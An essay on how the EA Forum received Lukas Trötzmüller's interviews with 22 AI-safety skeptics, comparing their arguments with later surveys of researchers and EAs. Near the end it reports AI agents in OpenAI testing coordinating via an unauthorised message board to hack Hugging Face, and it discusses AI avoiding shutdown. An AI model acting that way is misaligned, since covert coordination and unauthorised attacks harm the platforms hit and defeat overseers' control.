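# How the EA Forum received Lukas Trötzmüller's "Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety"

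## What did the post report, and how did readers respond?

*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reported on interviews with 22 effective altruists who doubted that advanced AI could plausibly wipe out humanity, or who thought their movement gave the danger too much weight. Lukas Trötzmüller posted the report on the EA Forum on 18 July 2022, and most of the discussion there took place within four days.

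Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members, called EAs, look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its causes include global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. The EA Forum is the movement's main public discussion site. Readers there vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, roughly indicates how much approval or interest a text attracted. Karma doesn't measure agreement with each claim, because a reader can upvote a list of arguments without accepting any of them.

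AI safety, as EAs mostly use the term, is work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work that people can do. By mid-2022 this work was prominent in the movement. 80,000 Hours, which advises EAs on careers, ranked AI first on its list of priorities. *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, a post on the forum, urged people who care about the far future and want their careers to matter to consider working on AI or on something that would shape its development. Not all EAs gave AI the same priority. In a 2020 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, EAs still chose global poverty as their top cause.

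EAs were arguing about money as well as careers. DavidNash (2022) collected much of this argument in *Monthly Overload of EA*, a roundup of links for August. The FTX Future Fund, a new funder of work on the long-term future, had committed over $130 million. GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities in global health, no longer expected to have enough money for all the good opportunities it would find. Benjamin Todd wanted EAs to stop speaking of a "funding overhang", Owen Cotton-Barratt explained what he had meant by the phrase, and Ruth Grace told students that it was fine not to go into AI. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees had been watching the grants of Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, where global health had led for years but AI safety had become a close second. The interviewee thought a shift this large needed an equally substantial justification.

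### How he chose and interviewed the skeptics

Trötzmüller asked people whether general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside cases where bad actors deliberately use AI as a tool, and whether AI safety was overrated as a cause within EA. He interviewed those who answered no to the first question or yes to the second. A "skeptic" could therefore think extinction by AI was a real possibility and object only to the share of attention it gets. He later commented that many interviewees did think AI could cause extinction. He had planned to publish figures for the two questions but decided against it, because most people who set out to discuss whether the cause was overrated kept returning to whether the danger was real.

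Trötzmüller recruited participants through the effective altruism subreddit and Facebook group, and the Slack channels of EA Groups and EA Germany. In his invitation, he asked roughly whether people had heard of existential risk from advanced AI and whether they thought it was small or negligible. He then said he was looking for EAs who believed that AI safety "gets too much attention and is overblown".

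The people who came forward were mostly not newcomers to the subject, though few had gone deep. Ten percent had spent less than 10 hours in total reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, half had spent 10 to 50 hours, a quarter 100 to 150, and the remaining 15% more than that. A quarter worked professionally with AI or machine learning, among them an AI developer, a data scientist and a doctoral student in computational neuroscience, and for another fifth it was a small part of the job. As for EA itself, 65% gave it five hours a week or less. (Every one of these shares is a multiple of five, which 22 people cannot produce exactly, so Trötzmüller either rounded or had answers from only 20.)

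In the interviews, Trötzmüller tried to understand people's views rather than change them. He raised counterarguments when they helped clarify what someone meant, and the post includes some of these exchanges, with his question in square brackets followed by the answer. Most of the text is direct quotation, lightly cleaned up. When someone had spoken at length, he proposed a shorter version and asked for their approval. He then grouped the quotations by argument, so readers can't follow one interviewee across headings. He did not count how often each argument came up, and he warns readers not to judge how common a view was by the length of its list, since five bullet points may come from five people or from one.

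### What the skeptics argued

The catalogue has 37 headings, 20 on why extinction by AGI seems implausible and 17 on why AI safety may be overrated within EA.

Several of the arguments against extinction rest on the view that AGI is a long way off. The most developed one starts from the fact that systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, capture statistical relationships in data. The interviewee agreed that general intelligence needs this ability but thought it also needs something that evolution gave humans and nobody has yet identified. If so, the success of statistical learning is no evidence that the missing part is any nearer. A translator made a similar point, saying that people had predicted for decades that machines would take over the profession, yet the translator was still fixing the machines' errors.

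Other interviewees accepted, for the sake of argument, that someone builds a very capable AI, but questioned how it would do the damage. They said companies would use it as a tool, and a person would review its proposed solutions before anyone acted on them. They also said an AI with its own plans would need money, electricity, chips and human helpers, and somebody would notice it acquiring them. One person argued that human power comes from millions of people organising over ten thousand years, so a single superintelligent actor without that background could never defeat humanity.

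One interviewee raised a more technical objection to a central argument for the danger of AGI. The argument holds that almost any goal gives an AI system instrumental incentives to avoid shutdown and gain resources, because both help it achieve that goal. The interviewee replied that a model learns either from training data or from simulated play against itself or another AI. Shutdown enters the model's objective only if training lowers the score whenever the machine is turned off, and developers can exclude those runs from the scoring. When Trötzmüller pressed, the interviewee conceded that an AI could carry out a plan of many steps, but denied that "don't get turned off" could become one of them under anything like the machine learning of the time.

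The interviewees gave conflicting arguments. Some thought the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its designers intend, was easy to solve because designers can write a goal that forbids the system to gather resources. Others thought it was impossible to solve because human goals conflict and keep changing. Trötzmüller warns that some of the arguments may look obviously wrong or contradictory and that some may contain factual errors.

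The objections in the second half of the catalogue are more about the EA movement than about AI, and they depend less on whether the risk is real. Some interviewees admired the people already working on AI safety so much that they saw no need for more, an objection Trötzmüller titled "The A-Team is already working on this". Someone else thought that EA was pushing more people towards the field than it had positions for, that some of them would have been better suited to other work, and that those who failed to find a job might feel guilty about it. One interviewee argued that small research institutes have no direct access to the models that companies such as OpenAI and Google build, so money for alignment should go to influencing those companies, their future staff and their regulators.

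Some interviewees also distrusted how EAs had come to believe in the danger. One suspected an echo chamber, because so many of the arguments seemed to go back to a few thinkers, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and people outside EA did not seem to reach the same beliefs independently. Another thought people were motivated by fear and the wish for status, and that clever people then justified what they had already chosen to do. One donor said, "I don't want to read short stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky any more," and wanted AI safety researchers to set out the technical problems in something like the GiveWell reports that donors can read before giving.

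### What Trötzmüller wanted from it

Trötzmüller had met many EAs in casual conversation over the preceding months who doubted the importance of AI safety. Some reasoned well, but others relied on arguments that he thought had already been convincingly refuted in texts they had never come across. He concluded that there was demand for better communication and offered the catalogue as material for it. He asked readers to look in each argument, including the bad ones, for hints about what existing explanations fail to make clear.

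Trötzmüller had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and already believed there was a substantial existential risk from AGI this century. He found only a few of the skeptics' arguments convincing, and the conversations did not meaningfully change his position, but they gave him a much deeper appreciation of how varied the counterarguments are.

The post ends with project ideas and a request for collaborators. Trötzmüller proposed a library of arguments modelled on Skeptical Science, a website that answers doubts about climate change at several levels of difficulty. He also suggested a "support hotline" for curious EAs and another round of interviews using the "double crux" method. In this method, two people look for a belief that would change both their conclusions if they changed their minds about it.

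### The comment thread

The archived copy shows 293 karma and 31 comments in 12 threads. Twenty-eight of the comments date from the first four days and two from August 2022. In the last, from November 2023, Kabir Kumar asked how many of the interviewees had since changed their minds, and nobody replied.

Readers mostly treated the post as audience research, roughly as Trötzmüller had presented it. Yonatan Cale called it "nice quality user research" and advised him to add a summary with his call for collaborators and his project ideas; the post now opens with one. Roddy MacSween, whose comment received the most karma (53), wanted groups of skeptical and worried EAs to rank the arguments so that one could compare their favourites. Marcel D hoped for a study of which lines of argument persuade which audiences. Raphaël S proposed mapping the points and their counterarguments in Kialo, a web application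 for structured debate, and offered to do it with a group of AI safety novices. Denise Melchin and Vaidehi Agarwalla raised doubts about whom Trötzmüller had interviewed and how he had invited them.

The longest thread, with 13 of the 31 comments, is about reading lists. A user called niplav took the complaint about short stories as a sign that EAs share the wrong texts, and the replies compare books and reports that might serve skeptics better. The thread also includes one of the highest-scoring comments on the post, a friendly suggestion to niplav about where to put a parenthesis, which has 19 karma.

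Nobody rebutted the post's list of arguments point by point, and only two of the 12 top-level comments contradicted anything in it. The user niplav denied that AI safety research is confined to a few organisations around Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and levin described the faith in an "A-Team" as flawed. Nobody defended the skeptics' arguments at length either.

Trötzmüller wrote two replies, one to check that he had understood niplav and one to answer Agarwalla about the sample. He did not reply to jacobpfau, who asked what many readers must have wondered: which arguments were most common, and which were the interviewees' cruxes. The post could not show which were most common because Trötzmüller had not counted them.

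### Who linked to the post

GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, lists 19 links to *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* from other pages. The total is 13 if texts that appeared on both the EA Forum and LessWrong, a neighbouring forum, are counted once. None of the linking pages scored higher than the post. The links are a poor measure of the post's influence, however, because most are passing references.

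DavidNash listed the title under "Other AI" without comment. Eli Lifland's post of 22 July on his own hesitations about AI risk, which reached 216 points, mentioned Trötzmüller's interviews and Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers as two recent efforts to draw out the views of reasonable people who think concern about AI risk is misguided. In August, Future Matters, a newsletter about the long-term future, summarized the post in one paragraph and remarked on the uneven quality of the arguments.

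In August, somebody asked on the forum why no one outside EA seemed to care about AI, and assumed EAs generally agreed that AGI was the most pressing problem. Trötzmüller objected that he knew plenty of EAs who disagreed, and linked to his post as evidence. Later that month, a critic of the usual framework for alignment research, who worried that controllable AI would also serve bad actors, referred readers to the interviews for more criticism from EAs. The critic noted that the interviews contain many more arguments in a looser order, but did not discuss any of them.

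*Let's talk about uncontrollable AI*, from October 2022, is closer to the subject. It attributes part of the public's skepticism to words such as "AGI" and "superintelligence", which lead people to think that AI can't be dangerous until someone understands the human brain. Some of Trötzmüller's interviewees had argued the same thing, but the October post is about people outside effective altruism and does not discuss his interviews.

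Several of the remaining links come from field-building, the effort to bring more people and money into AI safety. They include the pilot study *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, by Gates and a co-author, and the interactive guide that Trötzmüller and Gates built.

Only one reader, levin, used a particular argument from the post. In a post urging more EAs to try technical safety research, levin linked to Trötzmüller's "A-Team" heading and observed that people who reject nearly all the other arguments still stay out of the field because they believe the right people are already in it. The wiki page *List of arguments against working on AI safety* includes Trötzmüller's post as a to-do item, a list still to go through.

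## Were the skeptics representative, and were their arguments strong?

Trötzmüller's invitation asked people whether they thought the risk from advanced AI was small or negligible. Vaidehi Agarwalla wondered whether this wording had biased his sample, because people can be very worried about alignment and still think that current approaches to it are hopeless. Someone like that might well call AI safety overrated, and so qualify for an interview, but not recognise themselves in the invitation. A user called thecommexokid offered their own view as an example. They thought the risk was high, and that nothing could be done about it without a major cultural upheaval across the whole developed world.

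Trötzmüller replied that the sample was biased in many ways. He had started recruiting on Reddit, then switched to Facebook, and had lost some interviews because of time zones or late replies. He wrote that nobody should treat the sample as representative, since he had been looking for a wide variety of arguments. He had nevertheless interviewed some people of the kind Agarwalla described, and "quite a few" who worried about alignment but didn't think it should get more resources. One interviewee in the catalogue held a view close to thecommexokid's, that nobody can meaningfully reduce the risk because a rogue researcher could always build AGI outside whatever controls exist. So the wording did not exclude this group, though it may have discouraged many of them.

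The exchange also shows how the post's title can mislead. Many of the interviewees accepted that extinction was plausible, though "skeptical about AI safety" suggests people who think AI is harmless. Someone can accept that risk and still want the next million dollars to go to preventing pandemics, perhaps because AI safety already has enough money or because more money wouldn't help. Better evidence that AI is dangerous won't change that person's mind. Future Matters described the interviewees more carefully, as thinking that EAs overrate either the size of the risk or the importance of the cause. Without figures for the two positions, readers can't tell how many of the 22 held each.

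### What 22 interviews can show

Suppose Trötzmüller had drawn his 22 interviewees at random from all the skeptics in EA, and each had mentioned every argument they believed. If 10% of skeptics believed a certain argument, he would miss it about one time in ten (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098). If only 5% believed it, he would miss it about one time in three (0.95^22 ≈ 0.32).

He also would not have learned much about how common each argument was by counting the people who made it. If 11 of 22 randomly chosen skeptics had made the same argument, the share among all skeptics could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72% (the 95% confidence interval).

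The actual sample supports less than this. The calculation assumes that every skeptic was equally likely to be interviewed, but these 22 volunteered through a handful of online channels. People who use the same channel may have picked up their arguments from each other, and those who find the subject tedious probably did not volunteer for an hour-long interview. A larger sample would not fix this, because it would still miss any view whose holders were all put off by the invitation. The interviews do show that some EAs accept each of these arguments, which is enough for a catalogue.

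### How many EAs give AI a lower priority

The title could also give the impression that EAs in general are skeptical. The best evidence on that comes from Rethink Priorities' surveys of the movement. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) analysed about 1,850 responses and found that AI risk and global health tied as the highest-rated causes. About 70% of respondents thought AI should be the top priority or close to it, including 35% who put it at the top. AI's rating has risen steadily since the survey first included it, and AI and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen since 2022, the year of the interviews.

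That leaves roughly 30% who would give AI a lower priority. Not all of them would have passed Trötzmüller's test, since the group includes people who think AI deserves significant resources. The survey also had no questions about what share of resources AI already gets or whether AI could cause extinction. The figures therefore relate only loosely to his second question, whether the cause is overrated.

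Trötzmüller seems to have found skeptics where they are most common, among people less involved in EA. In the survey, people who described themselves as less engaged with EA rated AI as a lower priority, and engagement predicted respondents' priorities better than age, gender or any other factor tested. Among Trötzmüller's interviewees, 65% spent five hours a week or less on EA. But hours spent and self-described engagement are different measures, and the survey can't show whether involvement makes people worry about AI or whether those who don't worry become less involved.

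Pedersen and Moss's results also suggest a gap in the catalogue that the commenters did not raise. Respondents tended to rate AI higher if they thought effects on the very long-term future matter most, or if they were comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a high impact. Both views were more strongly associated with concern about AI than with concern about other existential risks. Trötzmüller left general arguments about longtermism out of his post unless they related to AI safety, so he may have omitted one of the main reasons EAs put other causes first.

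### How good the arguments were

Denise Melchin agreed with Trötzmüller that the strength of the arguments was very mixed. She thought he might have gotten better ones by interviewing people who knew more about the subject. Sixty percent of the interviewees had spent 50 hours or less on AI safety in total. But Melchin also found his sample useful, because people who build AI safety communities need to know what a diverse set of EAs currently finds persuasive.

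The newsletter Future Matters suggested that future research pick out the skeptics' most promising arguments, develop them more rigorously and seek feedback from people who don't share the skepticism.

Philosophers later did something similar, using arguments from the press rather than from EAs. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues observed that this kind of skepticism gets wide media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. They reconstructed three popular arguments as explicit premises and conclusions, then tested the premises. One argument is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today, partly because it feeds hype and investment. They found no evidence that it feeds either, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the faster development then made people worry.

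One of Trötzmüller's interviewees had made a similar complaint, saying the problems to work on were targeted advertising and the way Facebook has divided society. But this person's reason was that those problems already exist, while extinction is "staggeringly unlikely". The reply about hype and investment doesn't answer this argument, which depends on how likely extinction is.

Two commenters wanted to know how the arguments compared. Roddy MacSween proposed having skeptical and worried EAs rank them separately. This would give some indication of strength, because an argument that worried EAs also ranked near the top is probably better than one that only skeptics like. Besides prevalence and cruxes, jacobpfau asked which arguments are common only among people who have barely engaged with machine learning or AI safety. If basic exposure to these fields makes an argument less appealing, jacobpfau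 reasoned, there is little need to work on better messaging against it. Readers can't answer this question from the post, even for its own interviewees, because Trötzmüller reported exposure for the group as a whole and not alongside each quotation.

### Which arguments are common

The closest thing to a count comes from a survey of AI experts rather than EAs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews with AI researchers, then turned the top nine into statements that people could agree or disagree with. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

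Several of the statements resemble headings in Trötzmüller's catalogue:

| Statement in Field's survey | Experts who agreed | Nearest heading in Trötzmüller's post |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | The risk is too small |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Long timelines mean we should invest less |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | AGI will be used as a tool with human oversight |
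| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | Just switch it off |

None of the four had majority support, and none had much more support than the others. The figures measure prevalence, which jacobpfau had asked about, only among experts who chose to reply, and EAs' views may well differ.

Field's respondents also treated the size of the risk and whether to work on it as separate questions. While 43% thought people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

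### Which arguments are cruxes

A Forecasting Research Institute study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), examined the cruxes more thoroughly. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical. The total of 22 matches Trötzmüller's, but the skeptics were very different from his. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the wider EA community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

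Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued with each other online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the skeptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned participants' was 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

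Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for cruxes, which they defined strictly as the questions whose answers would shift people's estimates the most. Events would usually settle these questions by 2030. To illustrate how much a good crux could shift an estimate, they describe a concerned participant who starts at 25%, gives a 20% chance to an outcome that would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and would otherwise raise it to 29.7%. One of the best cruxes for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

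The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned participants' top questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. This suggests that MacSween's two rankings would differ considerably, although the participants ranked future events rather than arguments.

The timing of AGI also didn't divide the concerned participants and the skeptics in the way Trötzmüller's catalogue might suggest. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how quickly the world would change after that. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450.

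Some of Trötzmüller's interviewees found extinction plausible but thought AI safety was overrated as a cause. Some of the skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study held nearly the reverse position, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Whether exposure changes minds

Field found that experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less skeptical. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the argument about instrumental incentives, also had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with agreement that the risks are overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already fear AI have more reason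 to learn these terms, and 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, so the pattern could arise even if learning the terms changed nobody's mind.

Field also used a better method, randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings, including a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the readings had an effect. The test was weak because each reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading.

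Longer exposure to the arguments seems to have more effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. There was no comparison group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and the audience was hardly skeptical, with a median estimate of about 50% beforehand. Kestin and Soares also asked how confident people were in their estimates and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, but they didn't ask about particular objections, so their results can't show which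 objections lose their appeal, which is what jacobpfau wanted to know.

Rosenberg and colleagues' skeptics, by contrast, hardly changed their minds in 80 hours, even though they understood the other side's arguments and could summarise them well. Trötzmüller's interviewees fall somewhere between the two groups. Only 10% of them, about two people, had spent less than ten hours on AI safety, so most had had far more exposure than one evening's talk and were still skeptical.

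## Which objections did readers answer, and do the answers hold?

Readers answered only a few of the dozens of objections in the catalogue. In the comment thread, they replied to the complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky's short stories and to the belief that an "A-Team" is already dealing with the problem. Nobody there answered the claims that experts aren't alarmed and that believers are biased, but Eli Lifland discussed both four days later in a post about his own hesitations.

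### Yudkowsky's short stories

The interviewee who was tired of the short stories wanted evidence that research projects are effective. Trötzmüller lists this next to another request, perhaps from the same person, that researchers publish their technical approaches. Whoever made the second request had heard only analogies such as the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips, whereas climate scientists can explain in detail how the atmosphere works.

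A user called niplav replied that rigorous texts exist but EAs recommend them too rarely. As examples, niplav listed Ajeya Cotra's report on when advanced AI might arrive, Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and, with some reservation, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. The user was disappointed to have met EAs who were curious about AI safety but had read only two bleak posts by Yudkowsky, which niplav thought might be true but were poor introductions. But niplav also conceded that the longer works might not satisfy skeptics, who might not bother to read a report of over 100 pages.

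The four works on niplav's list answer the charge that there is nothing but stories, but they don't meet either request, because they mostly argue that there is a problem. Someone deciding where to give money could read all four and still not know whether any research project had made AI safer. Another user, Lumpyproletariat, offered to find skeptics the Yudkowsky stories that addressed their particular cruxes, but the interviewee didn't want stories.

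Readers also disagreed about which texts persuade. A user called ekka preferred *Human Compatible* because it felt more grounded in reality, and would have taken AI risk less seriously after reading only the others on the list. Oliver Sourbut also rated the book highly but found its ending too optimistic, as though Russell already had a solution. Quadratic Reciprocity, a former skeptic, named a short post by Cotra, "Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", as persuasive. This reader had suspected that the size of the danger depended on how machine learning works, and had not been convinced by Yudkowsky's writing because it tended not to use concepts from the field.

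In December 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns published a small test of such texts, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They gave eight pieces to about 28 machine learning researchers, picked at random from authors at three leading conferences. The researchers rated each piece from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI" came first on all three. Cotra's post, which Quadratic Reciprocity had recommended, came second to last overall, and Carlsmith came last. But Carlsmith's entry was the first 37 minutes of a talk, not the report niplav had in mind, and Russell's, which ranked in the middle, was a 2014 essay. In their comments, the researchers objected to philosophy and speculation and wanted empirical evidence.

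These ratings are evidence against recommending niplav's list to machine learning researchers. They are weaker evidence about skeptical EAs, because most of those in Trötzmüller's sample didn't work with AI. Gates and Burns also noted that EAs tend to like Cotra's and Carlsmith's writing.

The ratings also don't measure persuasion. LessWrong readers of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that nobody had asked the researchers how much each text changed their minds. They also noticed that Steinhardt barely mentions existential risk, so his posts may have done well because they left out the controversial part. But the researchers liked a talk by Gates almost as much (5.4 against Steinhardt's 5.7), even though it deals with alignment and existential risk throughout. The gap could easily be chance in a group this small. The participants probably knew that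 Gates was running the study, though Gates saw no sign that this made them rate more kindly.

As niplav also pointed out, the field extends well beyond the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but not every interviewee had overlooked this. One credited progress on alignment to small groups inside companies such as OpenAI and Google, and thought MIRI had done little beyond drawing attention to the issue. Having more organisations also doesn't rule out an echo chamber, since people at many institutes could all have got their ideas from the same few writers.

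### The A-Team

The user levin (now tlevin) answered the A-Team argument by linking to their own post, published 18 days before Trötzmüller's. tlevin (2022) estimated in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* that only 100 to 200 people did technical research on AI safety full time. tlevin thought EAs overestimate the number because these people are unusually visible in the movement. At an EA conference in Boston, 89 of about 970 attendees had listed such research as an area of expertise. tlevin looked at the first five alphabetically and found four undergraduates and one doctoral student.

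EAs then compare themselves with the visible researchers and conclude that their own strengths must lie elsewhere. tlevin thought that the researchers' only advantage is sometimes a vocabulary that a newcomer could learn in a couple of weeks.

The figures show that the field was small, but the interviewee had already allowed for that. The interviewee claimed that people in AI safety are more competent than people in fields with more staff and money, and a headcount can't refute that. The post even lends the claim some support, since tlevin reports that some people in the field think only a handful of extraordinary minds can make the necessary breakthroughs and that merely brilliant people would get in the way. Mostly because this seemed plausible, tlevin was only about 70% confident that more than half of early-career EAs should try technical research.

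In May 2023, tlevin withdrew the conclusion in a note at the top of the post, writing that most early-career EAs should now try to contribute to AI governance, except those with outstanding talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. Governance had come to look more tractable to tlevin, and alignment research less so.

tlevin's retraction withdraws the advice to go into technical research, but it doesn't support the A-Team objection, because if alignment research is harder than it looked, the people doing it are less likely to succeed, however good they are. The retraction does bring tlevin's view closer to that of the interviewee who preferred influencing AI companies and regulators to funding small institutes.

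Some insiders have lost confidence as well. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report for the news site Axios that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. "Many employees" could still be a small share of staff, and they may not be the safety researchers the interviewee admired. Doubting that a model is safe to release is also a much weaker claim than predicting extinction. But the interviewee's confidence was in the people, not in any result they had achieved, so doubt among their colleagues counts against it.

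### Unalarmed experts and biased believers

Under the heading "People are not alarmed", an interviewee says more people would speak up if AI safety were really such an issue, and finds it shocking that 41% of AI researchers think safety already gets enough attention. The next point in the list is that even most AI safety researchers expect to solve the problem in time, so the "small group of doomsayers" might be wrong.

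Lifland listed "Many smart people disagree" among the hesitations that he thought should potentially affect his view of the risk. He quoted an argument that when many people don't bother to engage with a case, that is some evidence against it. He also thought that anyone who wants to have a big impact must at some point act on arguments that many reasonable people dispute. That may justify working on AI safety despite the disagreement, but it gives no reason to think the people who disagree are wrong.

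Surveys can at least show how many researchers disagree, and about what. Seventeen days after the interviews came out, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the first results of a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Of the machine learning researchers who answered, 69% thought society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. So at most 31% thought it had enough, well below the interviewee's 41%.

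The next round, in 2023, had 2,778 participants, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, put the share at 70%. (It gives 68% for 2022, slightly below the first report's figure.) So the interviewee was wrong about how researchers see safety work. The surveys do support the claim that most researchers are optimistic. In 2023, 68% thought that machines able to do every task better than people were more likely to be good than bad for humanity, and 55% thought that people's worries about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. But 48% of the optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

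People can also support safety research without sharing EA's priorities. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any AI research mainly aimed at minimizing risks, which includes work on biased software. They also asked about a problem Russell had raised, that an advanced AI may give you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. While 54% of participants called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Skeptics who object only to how much attention AI safety gets could cite that result.

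A more recent survey seems to favour the skeptics more strongly. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers surveyed in mid-2024. Asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast the probability of extinction, which they think hides how uncertain and varied the researchers' views are.

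The two results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about criminals using AI, which is already happening. Self-selection may also have skewed both surveys. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and the 4,260 respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey were about 4% of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses the suspicion that worried researchers were more willing to respond. Among participants who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median chance of extinction or something similarly bad was still 5%.

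Interviewees gave several reasons to think believers are biased. They suspected people in tech of falling for an idea that makes their daily work the most important in history. They compared AI safety researchers with medical students who think they have the diseases they are studying, and remarked that those who call for more money for the field also earn their living from it. Lifland had similarly wondered whether it was a coincidence that people who love maths had concluded that the best way to save the world was to think about fun maths all day.

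Then he noticed that he distrusted worried experts because the conclusion suited them and worried novices because they didn't know enough. By applying both rules, he would dismiss everyone who was worried. It reassured him that the people concerned about AI include experts such as Russell and non-experts such as most of the team at 80,000 Hours.

This deals with suspicion based on expertise, but a commenter pointed out that experts and novices may share a bias because both find AI exciting, and Lifland added the point to his post. A desire for status could also bias both groups. A better answer to the charge is Lifland's list, elsewhere in the post, of his own motives for doubting the risk. He enjoys being contrarian, he wants children and finds it hard to accept that AI might kill them, and he likes being proved right but wouldn't live to enjoy it if he correctly predicted doom. If a motive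 discredits a belief, motives like these discredit skepticism too, and readers have to return to the arguments.

People still complain of an echo chamber. A commenter on the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, told them to read memos by central figures and then polled them. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. AI Impacts avoids this particular problem by writing to every author it can reach from the main AI conferences and a leading journal.

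### How the objections stand in 2026

Kabir Kumar asked how many of the interviewees have changed their minds, and no one in the thread has answered. Gates did follow up with the AI researchers in the other interview project. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% said five to six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But those are different people, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds.

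Several of Trötzmüller's interviewees mentioned what would change their minds or what they found missing, and some of it has since happened. One wanted to know which AI systems had already gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents behaved. One of the three investigators was Ajeya Cotra, whose report niplav had recommended four years earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents that METR had documented across the major AI companies.

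The hack also weakens the argument that people will always check an AI's solutions before anyone acts on them, since OpenAI's agents planned the hack and carried it out.

The claim that progress is slow is also out of date, and it was already doubtful in 2022. The issue of Future Matters that summarised the interviews also covered a forecasting contest in which AI had advanced much faster than forecasters predicted on all three benchmarks. AI Impacts' survey participants then moved their 50% date for machines that outperform humans at every task from 2060 to 2047 within a year. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from 2026, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months before. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees had said that if AGI were 20 years away, EAs should "definitely" invest a lot of effort, even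 if the effort was unlikely to succeed.

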